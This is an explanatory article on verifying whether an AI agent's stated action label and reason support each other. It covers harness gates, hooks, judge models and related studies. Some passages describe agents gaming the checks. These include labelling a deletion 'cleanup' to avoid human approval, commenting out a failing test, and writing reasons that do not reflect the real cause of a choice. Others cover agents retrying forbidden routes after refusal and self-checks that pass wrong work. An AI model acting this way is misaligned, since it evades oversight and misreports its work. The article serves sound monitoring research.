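# Checking whether a language model's reasoning supports the classification it states in an agent system

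## How agents state a classification and what depends on it

Some software systems built on language models require the model to state, before it acts, what kind of action it is about to take and why. The model chooses the kind from a fixed list of labels, such as "cleanup", "bug" or "safe", and usually gives its reasons in a sentence or two of free text. Ordinary software then uses the label to decide what happens next. A program can easily ensure that the model supplies both a label and reasons. Checking that the reasons support the label is much harder, and doing so efficiently enough to check every action while the system runs is harder still. The problem has no settled name or founding paper, and the relevant work is scattered across software engineering, AI safety and the study of machine-written explanations.

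### Agents, tool calls, harnesses and gates

A large language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software uses that text to choose actions. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the path in advance. Designers ask for labels in both kinds of system, so "agent system" here means either.

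The model acts through tool calls. A tool is an operation that a programmer makes available to the model, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the programmer specifies the operations and the form of their arguments, and the model emits a structured request for one of them. The programmer's code runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then issues another request or stops. Because the model never runs an operation itself, ordinary code always holds the request before carrying it out, and a check meant to prevent a bad action has to run in that interval.

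This code is the harness, the ordinary program around the model that receives its tool calls and decides whether to run them. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) finds that the term is used loosely and proposes four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, manage what enters the model's context (the text available to the model at a given step), and contain at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. For example, code could meet the last condition by checking a file's path against a list of files the agent has made and refusing the call to delete it if the path is not listed. A prompt instruction to delete only its own files would not be enough, because the model could disobey it.

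A gate is a point where the harness does not proceed until some condition holds. The paper *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a pause for human approval as gates that may apply before a tool runs. Each gate needs information to test, and the command alone often doesn't provide enough.

### What the label decides

Suppose an agent is told to make a failing set of tests pass, and it runs a command that comments out one line of a test file. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) use this case in *EPISTEME* to show that a tool call does not reveal the agent's intent. The agent may have been exploring, or it may have disabled a test it could not satisfy, and the command is the same in both cases. A designer who wants different rules for the two cases needs another way to distinguish them, most obviously by using information from the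 model.

The simplest use of such a label is to choose a route. *Classify, then authorize*, a lesson from the web hosting company Vercel, shows how to build a router for requests to change a software library. The model reads each request and fills in a form: the type of work, the level of risk, whether the request is clear enough to act on, a confidence score, any open questions, and a rationale, which must not be empty. Ordinary code then picks one of four lanes. Unclear requests go to a manual lane. Changes to the public interface, the part of the library that other people's programs call, always wait for a person to approve a specification, even if they only add an optional setting. Documentation and bugs each have their own lane and need approval only when the risk is high, so a clear request to fix one sentence in the documentation doesn't have to wait.

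The lesson keeps authority in the code. For example, it warns against letting a classification with confidence above 0.95 skip approval, because a correct "public interface" label with high confidence would then bypass the gate. But the code can act only on the model's description of the request. If the model labels a public interface change as low-risk documentation, the rules will always send it to the documentation lane. None of the rules uses the rationale, so the request would be routed the same way if the model wrote "n/a" in that field.

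Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting customer-support messages, uses the same structure. Following the prompt, the model writes its reasoning and an intent label in separate tags, so that code can extract each and, for example, use the label alone to choose who handles the ticket. The guide measures accuracy by comparing labels with known correct answers, but it has no corresponding measure for the reasoning.

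Other systems use the label to decide whether a person reviews the action before it runs. Cline is a coding agent whose users can let "safe" commands run without asking for approval. According to Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the model flags whether each command needs approval, and the program has no fixed list of safe commands. For example, running tests commonly counts as safe and deleting files commonly does not, though Cline does not guarantee either. Microsoft's *Agent Reasoning* describes an agent for managing cloud services that classifies every action as safe, cautious or destructive. In its review mode, only destructive actions wait for a person's confirmation. In its autonomous mode, all three kinds run without confirmation, so the label no longer affects approval.

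A label can also go into a record for later audit, and here the most developed case is the epistemic agent, the design that Bobadilla and colleagues put forward from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. An ordinary shell tool, which runs text commands on a computer, takes one argument, the command. Theirs takes three: the command, a type and a reason. The type comes from a list of seven:

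- "collect-info": looking, without changing anything, in order to understand;
- "test-hypothesis": an experiment to confirm or refute a belief;
- "verify": repeating a known check on finished work, to produce evidence;
- "setup": preparing the environment, as a means to the task;
- "change-state": a lasting change that belongs to the deliverable, the result the user asked for;
- "revert": undoing an earlier change that proved wrong;
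- "cleanup": removing temporary artifacts that the agent created.

The first three types are read-only, and the other four change something. The purpose of an act determines its type, so the same test command may be "test-hypothesis" in the middle of a repair and "verify" at the end. The harness rejects any call without a proper type and reason, and it records each declaration in a journal next to the effects it observed. It checks the form of the declaration and the effects, but not the meaning of the reason. The tools for reading and editing files require only a reason. The harness assigns the type for these calls, so the type is not a claim by the model that could be found false.

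Bobadilla and colleagues counted 3,714 shell calls in 400 completed runs with two openly available models. The models declared 96.3% of these calls read-only. They gave only 137 calls one of the four state-changing types, labelling 98 "change-state" and the other 39 "setup", "revert" or "cleanup". The labels that an approval rule would depend on are therefore rare in this setting.

### A deleted folder

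An invented example with these types helps separate the different questions. An agent has been repairing a program. Near the end, it asks to delete a folder, declares the type "cleanup", and gives the reason "I created this folder for a test and no longer need it." The operator has added a rule to the harness that a person must approve every "change-state" call, while "cleanup" calls run immediately. The published prototype has no such rule, but Cline and Microsoft's agent have similar ones. The rule is sensible because it spares people from repeatedly approving the removal of an agent's own scratch files.

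The correct label depends on who made the folder and whether anyone meant to keep it, which the delete command does not show. The label the model chooses determines whether a person reviews the deletion. Wrongly writing "change-state" interrupts someone needlessly, but wrongly writing "cleanup" removes the review that might have caught the error.

When a classification is sound, the model states a label and a reason, the reason supports the label, the reason is true, the label is correct, and the reason led the model to the label. Each of these conditions can fail even when the ones before it hold.

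An empty reason field fails the check for presence, and a program can detect this. If the model fills the field with "This folder is large and the project has too many folders", a reason is present, but it does not support "cleanup", because a folder's size has no bearing on who created it. "The user asked me to remove the old export module" would be a worse reason. If that were true, the deletion would be part of the deliverable and the proper label would be "change-state", with the approval that goes with it. Support is a relation between the reason, the label and the label's definition, so one can judge it without looking at the disk.

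If the folder in the original sentence was already there when the agent started and holds a colleague's measurements, the agent's reason is false, though it would justify the label if it were true. A model can make this error without intending to deceive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a report on a system that screens a coding agent's actions, lists among its threats the "honest mistake" in which an agent wrongly assumes that a branch of the code is its own or that a shared resource exists only for testing. Finding the error requires checking more than the agent's words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction in testing between what an agent says and the outcome. A booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

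A reason can be true and support the label even though the label is wrong. Suppose an agent labels the deletion of a folder "cleanup" because it created the folder for a test and no longer needs it. The reason is true, but the user has since saved some notes in the folder. The deletion would therefore destroy files that the agent did not create, so it is not "cleanup" on the definition above. (Bobadilla and colleagues' checker counts a "cleanup" that deletes such a file as a contradiction.) This can happen only if "support" means something weaker than logical entailment, since a true reason that entailed the label would guarantee that the label was right. But the short reasons that models write into tool calls seldom entail the label. They support it by making it the reasonable choice unless some unmentioned fact counts against it, so unmentioned facts need a separate check.

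Finally, suppose the folder is the agent's, it contains nobody else's files, and "cleanup" is the right label. But the model chose "cleanup" because several "change-state" calls had stalled earlier in the session while they waited for approval, and it would have put the same label on any folder that was blocking its work. The stated reason is true and supports the label, but it is not why the model chose it. The journal entry is identical to the one in the sound case. This call does no harm, but a later one could, because the next folder may belong to someone else. Detecting the fault would require changing the circumstances, for example by giving the model a folder it did not make or by lifting the approval rule, and seeing whether the label changes.

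A label can be right even when the stated reason for it is false, so these variants are not ordered steps in which failing one rules out all the later ones. Suppose the agent made the folder to unpack a download but writes that it made the folder for a test. The reason is false, but the label is right because the folder is still a temporary artifact that the agent created. A check that blocked every call with a false reason would stop this harmless deletion, while a check on the label alone would allow it but miss that the model's account of its own work is unreliable.

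In other domains, language models commonly reach right answers through bad reasoning. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites the ProcessBench benchmark, where the rate of invalid reasoning that ended in a correct answer reached 51.8% on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. In medicine, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers often depended less on the stated reasoning than incorrect ones did. Neither paper studies labels on tool calls, where the rate may be quite different, but their findings make it unsafe to assume that a correct label was reached through sound reasoning.

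| Question | Term | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are a label and a reason present? | Presence | The tool call itself |
| Does the reason support the label? | Support | The reason, the label and the label's definition |
| Is the reason true? | Grounding | The record of the session and the state of the files |
| Is the label right? | Correctness | The definition and all the relevant facts, including those the reason omits |
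| Did the reason produce the label? | Faithfulness | Further runs with the reason or the circumstances changed, or measurements inside the model |

Semantic verification is the name used here for checks on what the label and reason mean, beyond their being there and well formed.

### The same questions under other names

Researchers have studied most of these questions, though seldom for agents and rarely in the same terms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measures something very close to support. A model judges whether a piece of code meets its requirements and explains its verdict. A second model, told to ignore whether the code is correct, then checks only whether the explanation agrees with the verdict. The paper calls this "self-consistency", an unfortunate name because the term more often means sampling several answers from a model and taking the most common one.

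*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) checks support and grounding separately. It uses a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) to determine whether the conclusion follows and whether the reasoning contains false premises. The survey of reasoning traces uses "validity" for the logical correctness of a step and "groundedness" for the step's agreement with the information in the query. Groundedness in this sense is narrower than grounding in the folder case, because the user's request usually won't mention who made the folder.

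The link between reason and label is usually called "faithfulness", and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, treats it separately from whether the reasoning is valid. Work on explanations also contrasts faithfulness with "plausibility", which *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) defines as whether an explanation looks convincing to people. Plausibility is not among the five questions. The sentence about the test folder is plausible in nearly every version of the case, including the one in which the folder holds a colleague's measurements, so a reviewer who sees only that sentence will probably approve the deletion.

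## What a program can check without understanding the reasoning

Ordinary code can check a good deal about a tool call before anyone interprets the sentence in its reason field. Let r be the record that the harness holds when a call arrives: the call with its label and reason, the log of earlier calls and their results, and any measurements the harness has taken of the files. An observable checkpoint is a function C, implemented in ordinary code, that returns "pass" or "fail" for every possible r without consulting a language model. The harness runs the call only if C(r) is "pass".

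The designer usually cares about some condition P in the world, for example that the agent made the folder it wants to delete. Sometimes C and P are equivalent because P is itself a fact about the record. For instance, a call has a type exactly when its type field holds one. More often C is a proxy for P, so it may fail calls for which P holds (a false positive) or pass calls for which P does not hold (a false negative). Several of the advantages people claim for checkpoints apply to C but not to P.

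### From a filled field to a matching command

In the earlier example, a request to delete a folder is labeled "cleanup". The weakest checkpoint verifies only that the call has a label and a reason. A stronger one verifies that the label is on the permitted list, so that every later rule that depends on the label can use it. A minimum length for the reason excludes blanks and one-word entries. These checks read only the pending call, and none of them shows who made the folder.

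The harness needs the log to check that steps happen in a required order. For example, it could refuse a "cleanup" call unless an earlier entry shows the agent creating the same folder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, gives the example that authentication must come before access to data. If a programmer has fixed the possible paths in advance, code can check the order before anything runs. AgentProof, a system in the survey, examined 18 such workflows and found that 55% failed a policy on human approval gates. It checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. If the agent chooses its own steps, the harness has to check the order at each call.

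Evidence that a tool ran is stronger still, because the model does not write it. When a command finishes, it returns an exit code (by convention, 0 for success), which the harness stores with the output. If a rule bars the agent from reporting success until the tests have returned 0 since its last edit, checking compliance therefore does not rely solely on what the agent reports.

The strongest kind of check compares the declared type with the command. If a call labeled "collect-info" deletes a file, the command contradicts the label, and code can detect this without knowing anything about the task. This comes closest to checking what the label means, since being read-only is part of the definition of "collect-info". However, the check covers only the part of a definition that concerns effects, so it cannot distinguish "test-hypothesis" from "verify", which differ only in the agent's purpose.

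### The epistemic agent's gates

The epistemic agent's shell tool applies several of these checks in turn. If a call has no type, the harness returns an error listing the seven permitted types, and the model must reissue the call. The type "explore" fails because it is not on the list. A 10-character reason fails because the minimum is 20, and the error message includes an instruction to explain the model's intent rather than the command's syntax. The reason for a "test-hypothesis" call must also state the belief under test and what would refute it.

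A reason can pass or fail the length rule regardless of whether it supports the classification. The harness would reject "I made this folder", which is a good reason for "cleanup", because it has only 18 characters. It would accept "The folder is too large", which has 23, although that is no reason for "cleanup". The rule does stop the model from leaving the field blank or writing a single word.

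The condition on hypotheses is harder for a program to check. Whether a sentence states a belief, and what would refute that belief, depend on meaning, and ordinary code can only look for outward signs of it. The agent's designers report that a frontier model mostly avoided the "test-hypothesis" label rather than invent a hypothesis. They regard this as the honest outcome, and they may be right. But a designer who adds a requirement to one label should expect the model to use the other labels more often, so the counts in the journal will partly reflect the requirement.

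The designers also propose checking whether a call's stated type matches what the call does. If the command in a "collect-info" call contains "rm", "mv", "git commit", "pip install" or the character ">", which sends output to a file, the call is labeled as an observation but contains a write. The harness could refuse it or require a different type. They also suggest that a "revert" call is mislabeled if it touches a file that no earlier "change-state" call mentioned.

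The rule for "revert" can reject a correct classification if applied literally. In the designers' demonstration, an agent repaired a script and then ran "python process_orders.py" as a "change-state" call. The script wrote a file named summary.json, which the command does not mention. Undoing this properly would have meant touching a file that no earlier call mentioned, so the rule would have refused the "revert". Checking the effects the harness observed, as Bobadilla and colleagues' checker does, avoids this mistake.

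In an earlier run with a weaker model, the agent wrote in the reason for a "test-hypothesis" call that the number of unique customers should be 4, and it named the four. The correct number was 7, because the script's documentation asked for distinct names across all orders. The reason was long enough and stated a belief, so code that examined only the form of the call could not have caught the error. A supervisor reading the journal could have noticed it before the final test exposed it. The designers acknowledge that the gates are shallow by design and that a stated reason is a claim about an intention, not evidence of one. They think the scheme makes the agent's reasoning legible but does not ensure that it is true.

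### Enforcing a rule outside the model

An operator can add such rules to an existing harness with a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs at a fixed point without relying on the model to call it. Anthropic's hooks reference for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a PreToolUse hook that runs after the model writes a tool call's arguments and before the call executes.

The reference gives an example in which the model asks to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The harness passes the tool's name and arguments to a short script, called a hook. The script finds "rm -rf" in the command and returns "deny" with an explanation. The harness then cancels the call and shows the model the explanation so it can choose another step. If the script finds no match, it returns no decision, and the call still has to go through the normal permission rules.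 If several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the others.

For a shell tool like the epistemic agent's, the same script could read the type and the reason and apply any of the rules above. Claude Code also lets a hook send the call to a language model for a decision. That check is still a gate, but it is not an observable checkpoint.

The guarantee also depends on the operator's settings. If a PreToolUse script crashes or exceeds its time limit, the call normally goes ahead, so an operator who wants a failed check to block the call must configure that. Anthropic also describes the filter that selects which shell commands trigger a hook as best-effort, and directs operators to the separate permission system for hard rules.

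### Four reasons to prefer checkpoints

The argument that checkpoints are easier than semantic verification has four premises: a checkpoint's condition is explicit, its verdict is repeatable, running it takes few resources, and an error can be traced to its source.

The condition is explicit because anyone can read the rule, but a well-formed rule may not express the requirement it was written for. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2% on meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better. A person also risks writing a rule that misses the requirement when trying to express "the agent may delete only what it no longer needs", though hardly when writing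 "the type must be one of these seven".

The best-supported premise is that a program's checks are repeatable. In *VReAct*, a design for building verification into agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) reserve the word "gate" for a deterministic check in program logic, such as a pattern match or a test runner. They call a check a "judge" if it asks a model a question that no gate can answer. A gate always gives the same verdict on the same input. They point out that this makes a gate repeatable but not necessarily correct, because it passes any error that its condition does not cover.

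A repeatable mistake at least needs only one repair. In a pilot of the design, an agent submitted a bare placeholder as its answer, and all seven answer gates admitted it. A judge caught the mistake, and a new gate to block it took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest running judges during development, writing gates for the mistakes they catch repeatedly, and keeping judges at run time only for questions of meaning.

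Comparing a label with a list takes a negligible amount of time, and AgentSpec, a language for writing run-time rules, needs milliseconds per rule. However, of the six enforcement systems Dantas and colleagues compare, only AgentSpec has a figure in milliseconds, and none of the studies in their survey reports how enforcement affects the total time of a task. Checking also adds work for the model, which has to write a reason for every call and make at least one further attempt after each rejection.

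A refusal can be traced to the rule that failed, which most judges don't make possible, but an error that passes leaves no record of what went wrong. One question in the VReAct pilot required four linked lookups to identify the son of an Italian navigator. The second lookup returned the wrong person, which led the third to return James Cook. Both answers were non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved text, so they passed every gate. Afoud and Wu argue that an additional gate, which their pilot did not include, could have detected that one step produced a person when the next needed a region.

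The rest of the pilot supports gates, but less strongly than its headline figures suggest. The agents used a small, 8-billion-parameter model and attempted five questions in 47 runs across five configurations. Without verification, all ten scorable runs reached the 12-step limit with no answer. With gates and no separate planning stage, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. But its second pass through the questions reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four correct answers from five questions.

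The gates rejected 24 outputs and the judges three. A third of the rejections in each group led to a correction, meaning that the agent's next attempt gave a different answer that the checks accepted, though not necessarily a right one. Afoud and Wu acknowledge a confound. The verified agents also had extra loop controls, including one that blocks identical repeated actions, and this control alone might have prevented the endless loops. The pilot therefore shows that gates often reject outputs and add little overhead, but not that they made the agents succeed.

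The balance between gates and judges may not carry over to stronger models. In exploratory runs with larger models, the agents finished and gave fluent answers, but the judge repeatedly rejected some for lack of evidence even though they had passed every gate. When a model reliably fills in every field correctly, form checks catch little, and they cannot detect the mistakes that remain.

### Whether a command changes anything

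Comparing the type with the command works only if code can tell whether the command changes something. Code can do this for simple commands such as "ls", which lists files, and "rm", which deletes them. But a check that uses a list of telltale words and characters will flag some harmless commands and miss some that make changes. A search for the text "a > b" writes nothing, but it contains the character that redirects output, so the check would reject a correctly labeled "collect-info" call. The command "python process_orders.py" writes a file, but the check would miss it because it contains nothing on the list.

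Longer lists reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them. Suppose a program D could tell, for every command, whether it would ever write a file. For any program Q that writes no files, the command "run Q, then write a file" writes a file exactly when Q finishes. D could therefore decide whether Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

A harness can sort commands into those that certainly only read, those that certainly write, and those it cannot classify, and treat the last group as writes. This is safe if no command in the first group writes, but it produces false positives, because commands that run a test suite or a short script would usually be unclassified. Models use such commands constantly for the read-only types "verify" and "test-hypothesis". Nearly all the shell calls in Bobadilla and colleagues' runs carried a read-only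 label, so even a modest share of unclassifiable commands among them would cause frequent interruptions.

The harness can instead compare the files before and after the command runs. Turing's result is not an obstacle here, because the harness measures what the command did and doesn't have to predict it. But it can detect a change only after the command has made it, unless it first runs the command in an isolated copy. Comparing files also won't detect a sent email or a change on a remote server.

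Even the file comparison is imperfect. Claude Code can record which files a shell command changed in a project, but Anthropic warns that the record may miss a change or include a file that another process altered at the same time. It advises using the record to find what to review rather than to enforce a policy.

### What a completed step is worth

Rules about completed steps have a different weakness. The log can prove that the agent ran a test, but this may be very weak evidence that its work is correct. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how weak in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. They had ten models work as agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, and located the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt the files as they stood at that point and ran the benchmark's official test on them, so that they could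 compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was right.

The agents ran some check after 99.53% of their first complete solutions. A checkpoint that only required agents to run a check would have passed nearly all of these solutions, although just 31.93% of those it examined were correct at that stage. Requiring solutions to pass the check would have helped somewhat. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.52% were correct, so their odds of being correct were little more than double the overall odds.

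The checks missed many errors, flagging only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. They passed 90.25% of the right ones. A reported error was much better evidence than a pass, since 92.65% of the flagged solutions were wrong. The agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they had correctly detected.

A more capable model can be worse at catching its own mistakes. GPT-5.5's checks caught 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.75% of its own. Solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were still more likely to be correct (64.21%, against 29.75% for Qwen3.5-9B), largely because 49.24% of its first solutions were already right, compared with 12.02% for Qwen3.5-9B.

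These figures depend on language models that annotated where each solution began and the result of its first check. On 20 human-reviewed runs, the annotators were right on all the relevant points in 77% to 87% of cases. All the agents ran in the same harness. The annotators counted any relevant check that found no problem as a pass, even if it only confirmed that a file existed, which helps explain why a pass was so uninformative.

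Some completed steps are highly informative. In one run, an agent had to finish a formal proof that addition is commutative. The proof compiler rejected the agent's first attempt, then accepted the corrected version. Because the compiler accepts only valid proofs, a rule that requires its approval tracks the real goal closely. An operator whose agent labels its actions can apply the same principle by naming the required test in the rule. If any command the model labels "verify" satisfies the rule, the model chooses the test and therefore determines how good the evidence is.

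### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature of the approaches they survey. AgentSpec, for example, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. But run-time monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences, and a sequence of permitted steps can still fail or do harm.

Blocking bad steps is not enough to produce good outcomes. In one study from the survey, a monitor intercepted up to 94% of the non-compliant actions of two open-weight models handling customer transactions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because after a refusal they kept trying other non-compliant ways to reach the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax". They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study in a narrow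 domain. Seven of the nine main claims they assess receive that rating.

Results appear to depend on what the harness offers the model after a refusal. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model to a compliant tool call instead of the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and measured task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The epistemic agent's error messages give only limited guidance, since they list the permitted types and the required contents of a reason but can't identify the right type.

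## Whether the reasoning supports the label

The epistemic agent's harness can require a reason of at least 20 characters, but it can't determine whether the reason is relevant to the type label declared with it. That requires comparing the reason with the label and its definition. The reason supports the label if a person who accepted every statement in it, and knew nothing else about the case, would be right to choose that label from the list according to the definitions.

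Whether reasoning supports a label depends on the label's definition, not on whether the reasoning is true. Suppose "cleanup" means removing temporary artifacts that the agent created. "I created this folder for a test and no longer need it" supports that label, even if a colleague made the folder. If the operator narrowed the definition to things the agent had created in the current session, the same sentence would not be enough, because the agent could have made the folder in an earlier session.

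### Asking a judge model

Ordinary code cannot make this comparison, so the usual method is to ask a judge model. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* contains a clear procedure, in which GPT-4o checked whether models' explanations agreed with their yes-or-no verdicts on code. Adapted to the folder, it has four steps:

1. The harness sends the judge the declared type, the reason, and the definitions of all seven types. It leaves out the session log and the files, so the judge has nothing with which to assess truth.
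2. The harness tells the judge to assume that the reason is true and not to consider whether the deletion is right.
3. The judge answers "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear".
4. The judge adds a confidence score and a short piece of evidence for its answer, so that a person can audit it.

The check should return "consistent" for the original sentence about the test folder, regardless of who made the folder. It should return "contradiction" for "The user asked me to remove the old export module", because that sentence supports the label "change-state" instead. "This folder is large and the project has too many folders" is "unclear", because none of the seven definitions involves size.

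The judge's task is harder with seven types than with two verdicts. An argument against "yes" is an argument for "no", but a reason can fail to support "cleanup" without supporting any other type, so the judge needs the definitions of the types. In the code-review study, the judge saw only the verdict and the explanation. That is enough to notice when the two contradict each other, but not when the explanation relies on a rule that doesn't exist.

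The study sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1% of them, the model faulted the program for breaking a requirement that the task did not contain. Such an explanation agrees with the verdict "no" but does not support it, because "no" means that the program fails the stated requirement. The equivalent for the folder would be "This folder is in the temporary directory, so removing it is cleanup." That reasoning does not support the label, because the definition of cleanup depends on who created the folder, not on where it is.

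### How often reasons and labels disagree

The code-review study took over 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct and a faulty program. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second asked for a verdict and then a short explanation, and a third, the "full" prompt, also asked for a corrected program. GPT-4o then checked the explanations.

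Across the three benchmarks, one model labeled 24 of its own explanations contradictory or unclear under the explanation prompt and 39 under the full prompt. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the count fell from 185 to 128. On MBPP, the largest benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's count rose from 60 to 89. On QuixBugs, the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 4 to 16 and Mistral Small 3.1's from 2 to 18. Asking for more output raised the count in four of these five comparisons.

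The study breaks down outright contradictions by model only:

| Model | Contradictions | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Verdict "no", explanation favorable (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Verdict "yes", explanation unfavorable (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Verdict "yes", explanation unfavorable (73%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | Verdict "yes", explanation unfavorable (72%) |

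These figures are counts rather than rates. If each model had explained every case under both prompts, it would have written a little over 2,800 explanations, and contradictions would make up about 2% of GPT-4o's and about 5% each of Gemini's and Mistral's. The true rates are probably higher, because the full prompt requested an explanation only after a "no". GPT-4o judged all the explanations, including its own, and there is no estimate of how often it misread a pair.

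When a model's label and explanation contradict each other, either one may be wrong. The models gave their labels first, so GPT-4o may sometimes have worked out the answer while explaining a rejection it could no longer change. It rejected correct programs far more often than it accepted faulty ones, so in many of its 61 contradictions the explanation was probably more accurate than the label. A harness that finds a contradiction should therefore have the model reconsider both. If the harness requests only a new explanation, the model may keep a wrong label and justify it more convincingly.

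A model asked to give its reasons before its label can still contradict them. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested six models with a response format that put the rationale before the verdict. The scenarios depend on what the word "previous" refers to. In one, a patient's dose went from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks ago, and an assistant now proposes 25 mg. The assistant must name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if the increase causes harm. That dose is 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. A grader claims that the assistant named the wrong value, and the model under test must mark the grader's assessment "correct" or "incorrect".

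The prompt specified that the verdict "correct" referred to the grader's assessment of the assistant's draft. In one trial, the assistant had named the right value, and GPT-5-mini concluded in its rationale that the grader was mistaken, yet it returned "correct". In another, the grader's criticism was sound, but GPT-5-mini rejected it in the rationale and again returned "correct". That second verdict happened to be right, so a score based on verdicts alone counts it as a success. Ekekezie did not measure how often this happened. Both verdicts would fit their rationales if GPT-5-mini had used "correct" to describe the draft instead of the grader's assessment. A judge that saw only the word "correct" and the rationale could misread the verdict in the same way.

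Another of these trials shows why a judge needs separate questions about support and correctness. With a single verdict, a model cannot report that a label is right but the argument for it is bad. The assistant had named 15 mg, and the grader rightly objected. But the grader argued that the previous dose on record was 15 mg, which undercuts the objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the draft was wrong, noticed that the grader had confused two senses of "previous", and marked the assessment incorrect. The experiment scored this as an error because the grader's conclusion was right. Ekekezie accepts that some of the recorded errors may be similar objections to the grader's reasoning.

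Models also differed in how well they settled these disputes. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the grader was right and cases where it was wrong, so blind guessing would score 0.5. Excluding one model that had helped write the scenarios, scores ranged from 0.156 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 0.965 for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort. There were only ten underlying scenarios, so the scores may not hold for other ambiguous words, but they make it risky to assume that any competent model can act as the judge.

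### A coherent case for the wrong label

A support check can catch contradictions and irrelevant reasons, but most wrong labels have explanations with neither problem. Under the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs from MBPP. The judge flagged only 17 of GPT-4o's explanations in the same test, so at least 434 of the 451 wrong rejections (96%) had explanations that passed.

*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models citing the same feature of a passage for opposite labels. The paper's detector of AI-written text, also called READER, is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes a rationale and then labels a passage "human" or "AI". One passage, written by a person, is a five-sentence story about a man's vacation in Florida. READER and GPT-5.2 both cited its very simple sentences, but READER called them typical of casual human writing and labeled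 the passage "human", while GPT-5.2 called them typical of a template and labeled it "AI". Each rationale supports its label, so a judge that saw only the rationales would have no reason to prefer one.

A model can easily argue for or against these labels. "AI" means that a machine wrote the passage but doesn't specify how the passage should look, so a model can cite almost any feature as evidence for either side. "Cleanup" is harder to argue either way because the reason has to address who created the folder, but a model can meet this requirement just by stating that it created the folder.

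Su and colleagues also measured how closely the rationales match the labels. They removed the words "AI" and "human" from READER's rationales and had a simple classifier predict READER's label from the remaining text. The classifier recovered the label in 99.87% of the cases READER had classified correctly and 97.80% of those it had misclassified. They conclude that the rationales are "not merely decorative". The figures show that the rationales fit the labels, but a rationale written only to justify a label already chosen would fit just as well.

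The same figures can illustrate what a support check is worth. Count a case as a pass if the classifier recovers the label, and as a failure if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the label is right by

P(pass | right label) / P(pass | wrong label) = 0.9987 / 0.9780 ≈ 1.02.

A failed check is much more informative than a pass. The check fails for 2.20% of wrong labels and 0.13% of right ones, so a failure is about 17 times more likely when the label is wrong. READER labeled 95.3% of its test passages correctly, so among 10,000 passages, about 9,530 labels would be right and 470 wrong. The check would flag only about 22 of these labels, 10 of them wrong and 12 right, so a flagged label would still be slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A pass would raise the chance that a label is right from 95.3% to 95.4%.

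The classifier is only a stand-in for a judge, since it learned which phrases go with which of READER's labels and did not apply a definition. The 2.20% figure for wrong labels may also rest on only about ten cases, because READER made only about 450 errors on its 9,600 test passages. A judge with a precise definition might fail many more wrong labels. However, a check that passes nearly every right label would have to fail about half of the wrong ones to double the odds that a label it passes is right, and the judge in the code-review study failed at most 4% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections on MBPP. Training a model to make its reasons agree with its labels could further lower the share of wrong labels that a judge fails, because those labels would also come with better arguments.

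Looking for the right consideration in the stated reason does not help much, because a rationale can contain the correct argument and still make a coherent case for the wrong verdict. In 4,200 trials of Ekekezie's experiment, the grader explained plainly why the assistant's value was wrong, and models still rejected the criticism in 178 of them. According to another language model that classified the rationales, all 178 gave the right reading of "previous", but in 176 the model being tested then set that reading aside in favor of the label on the record.

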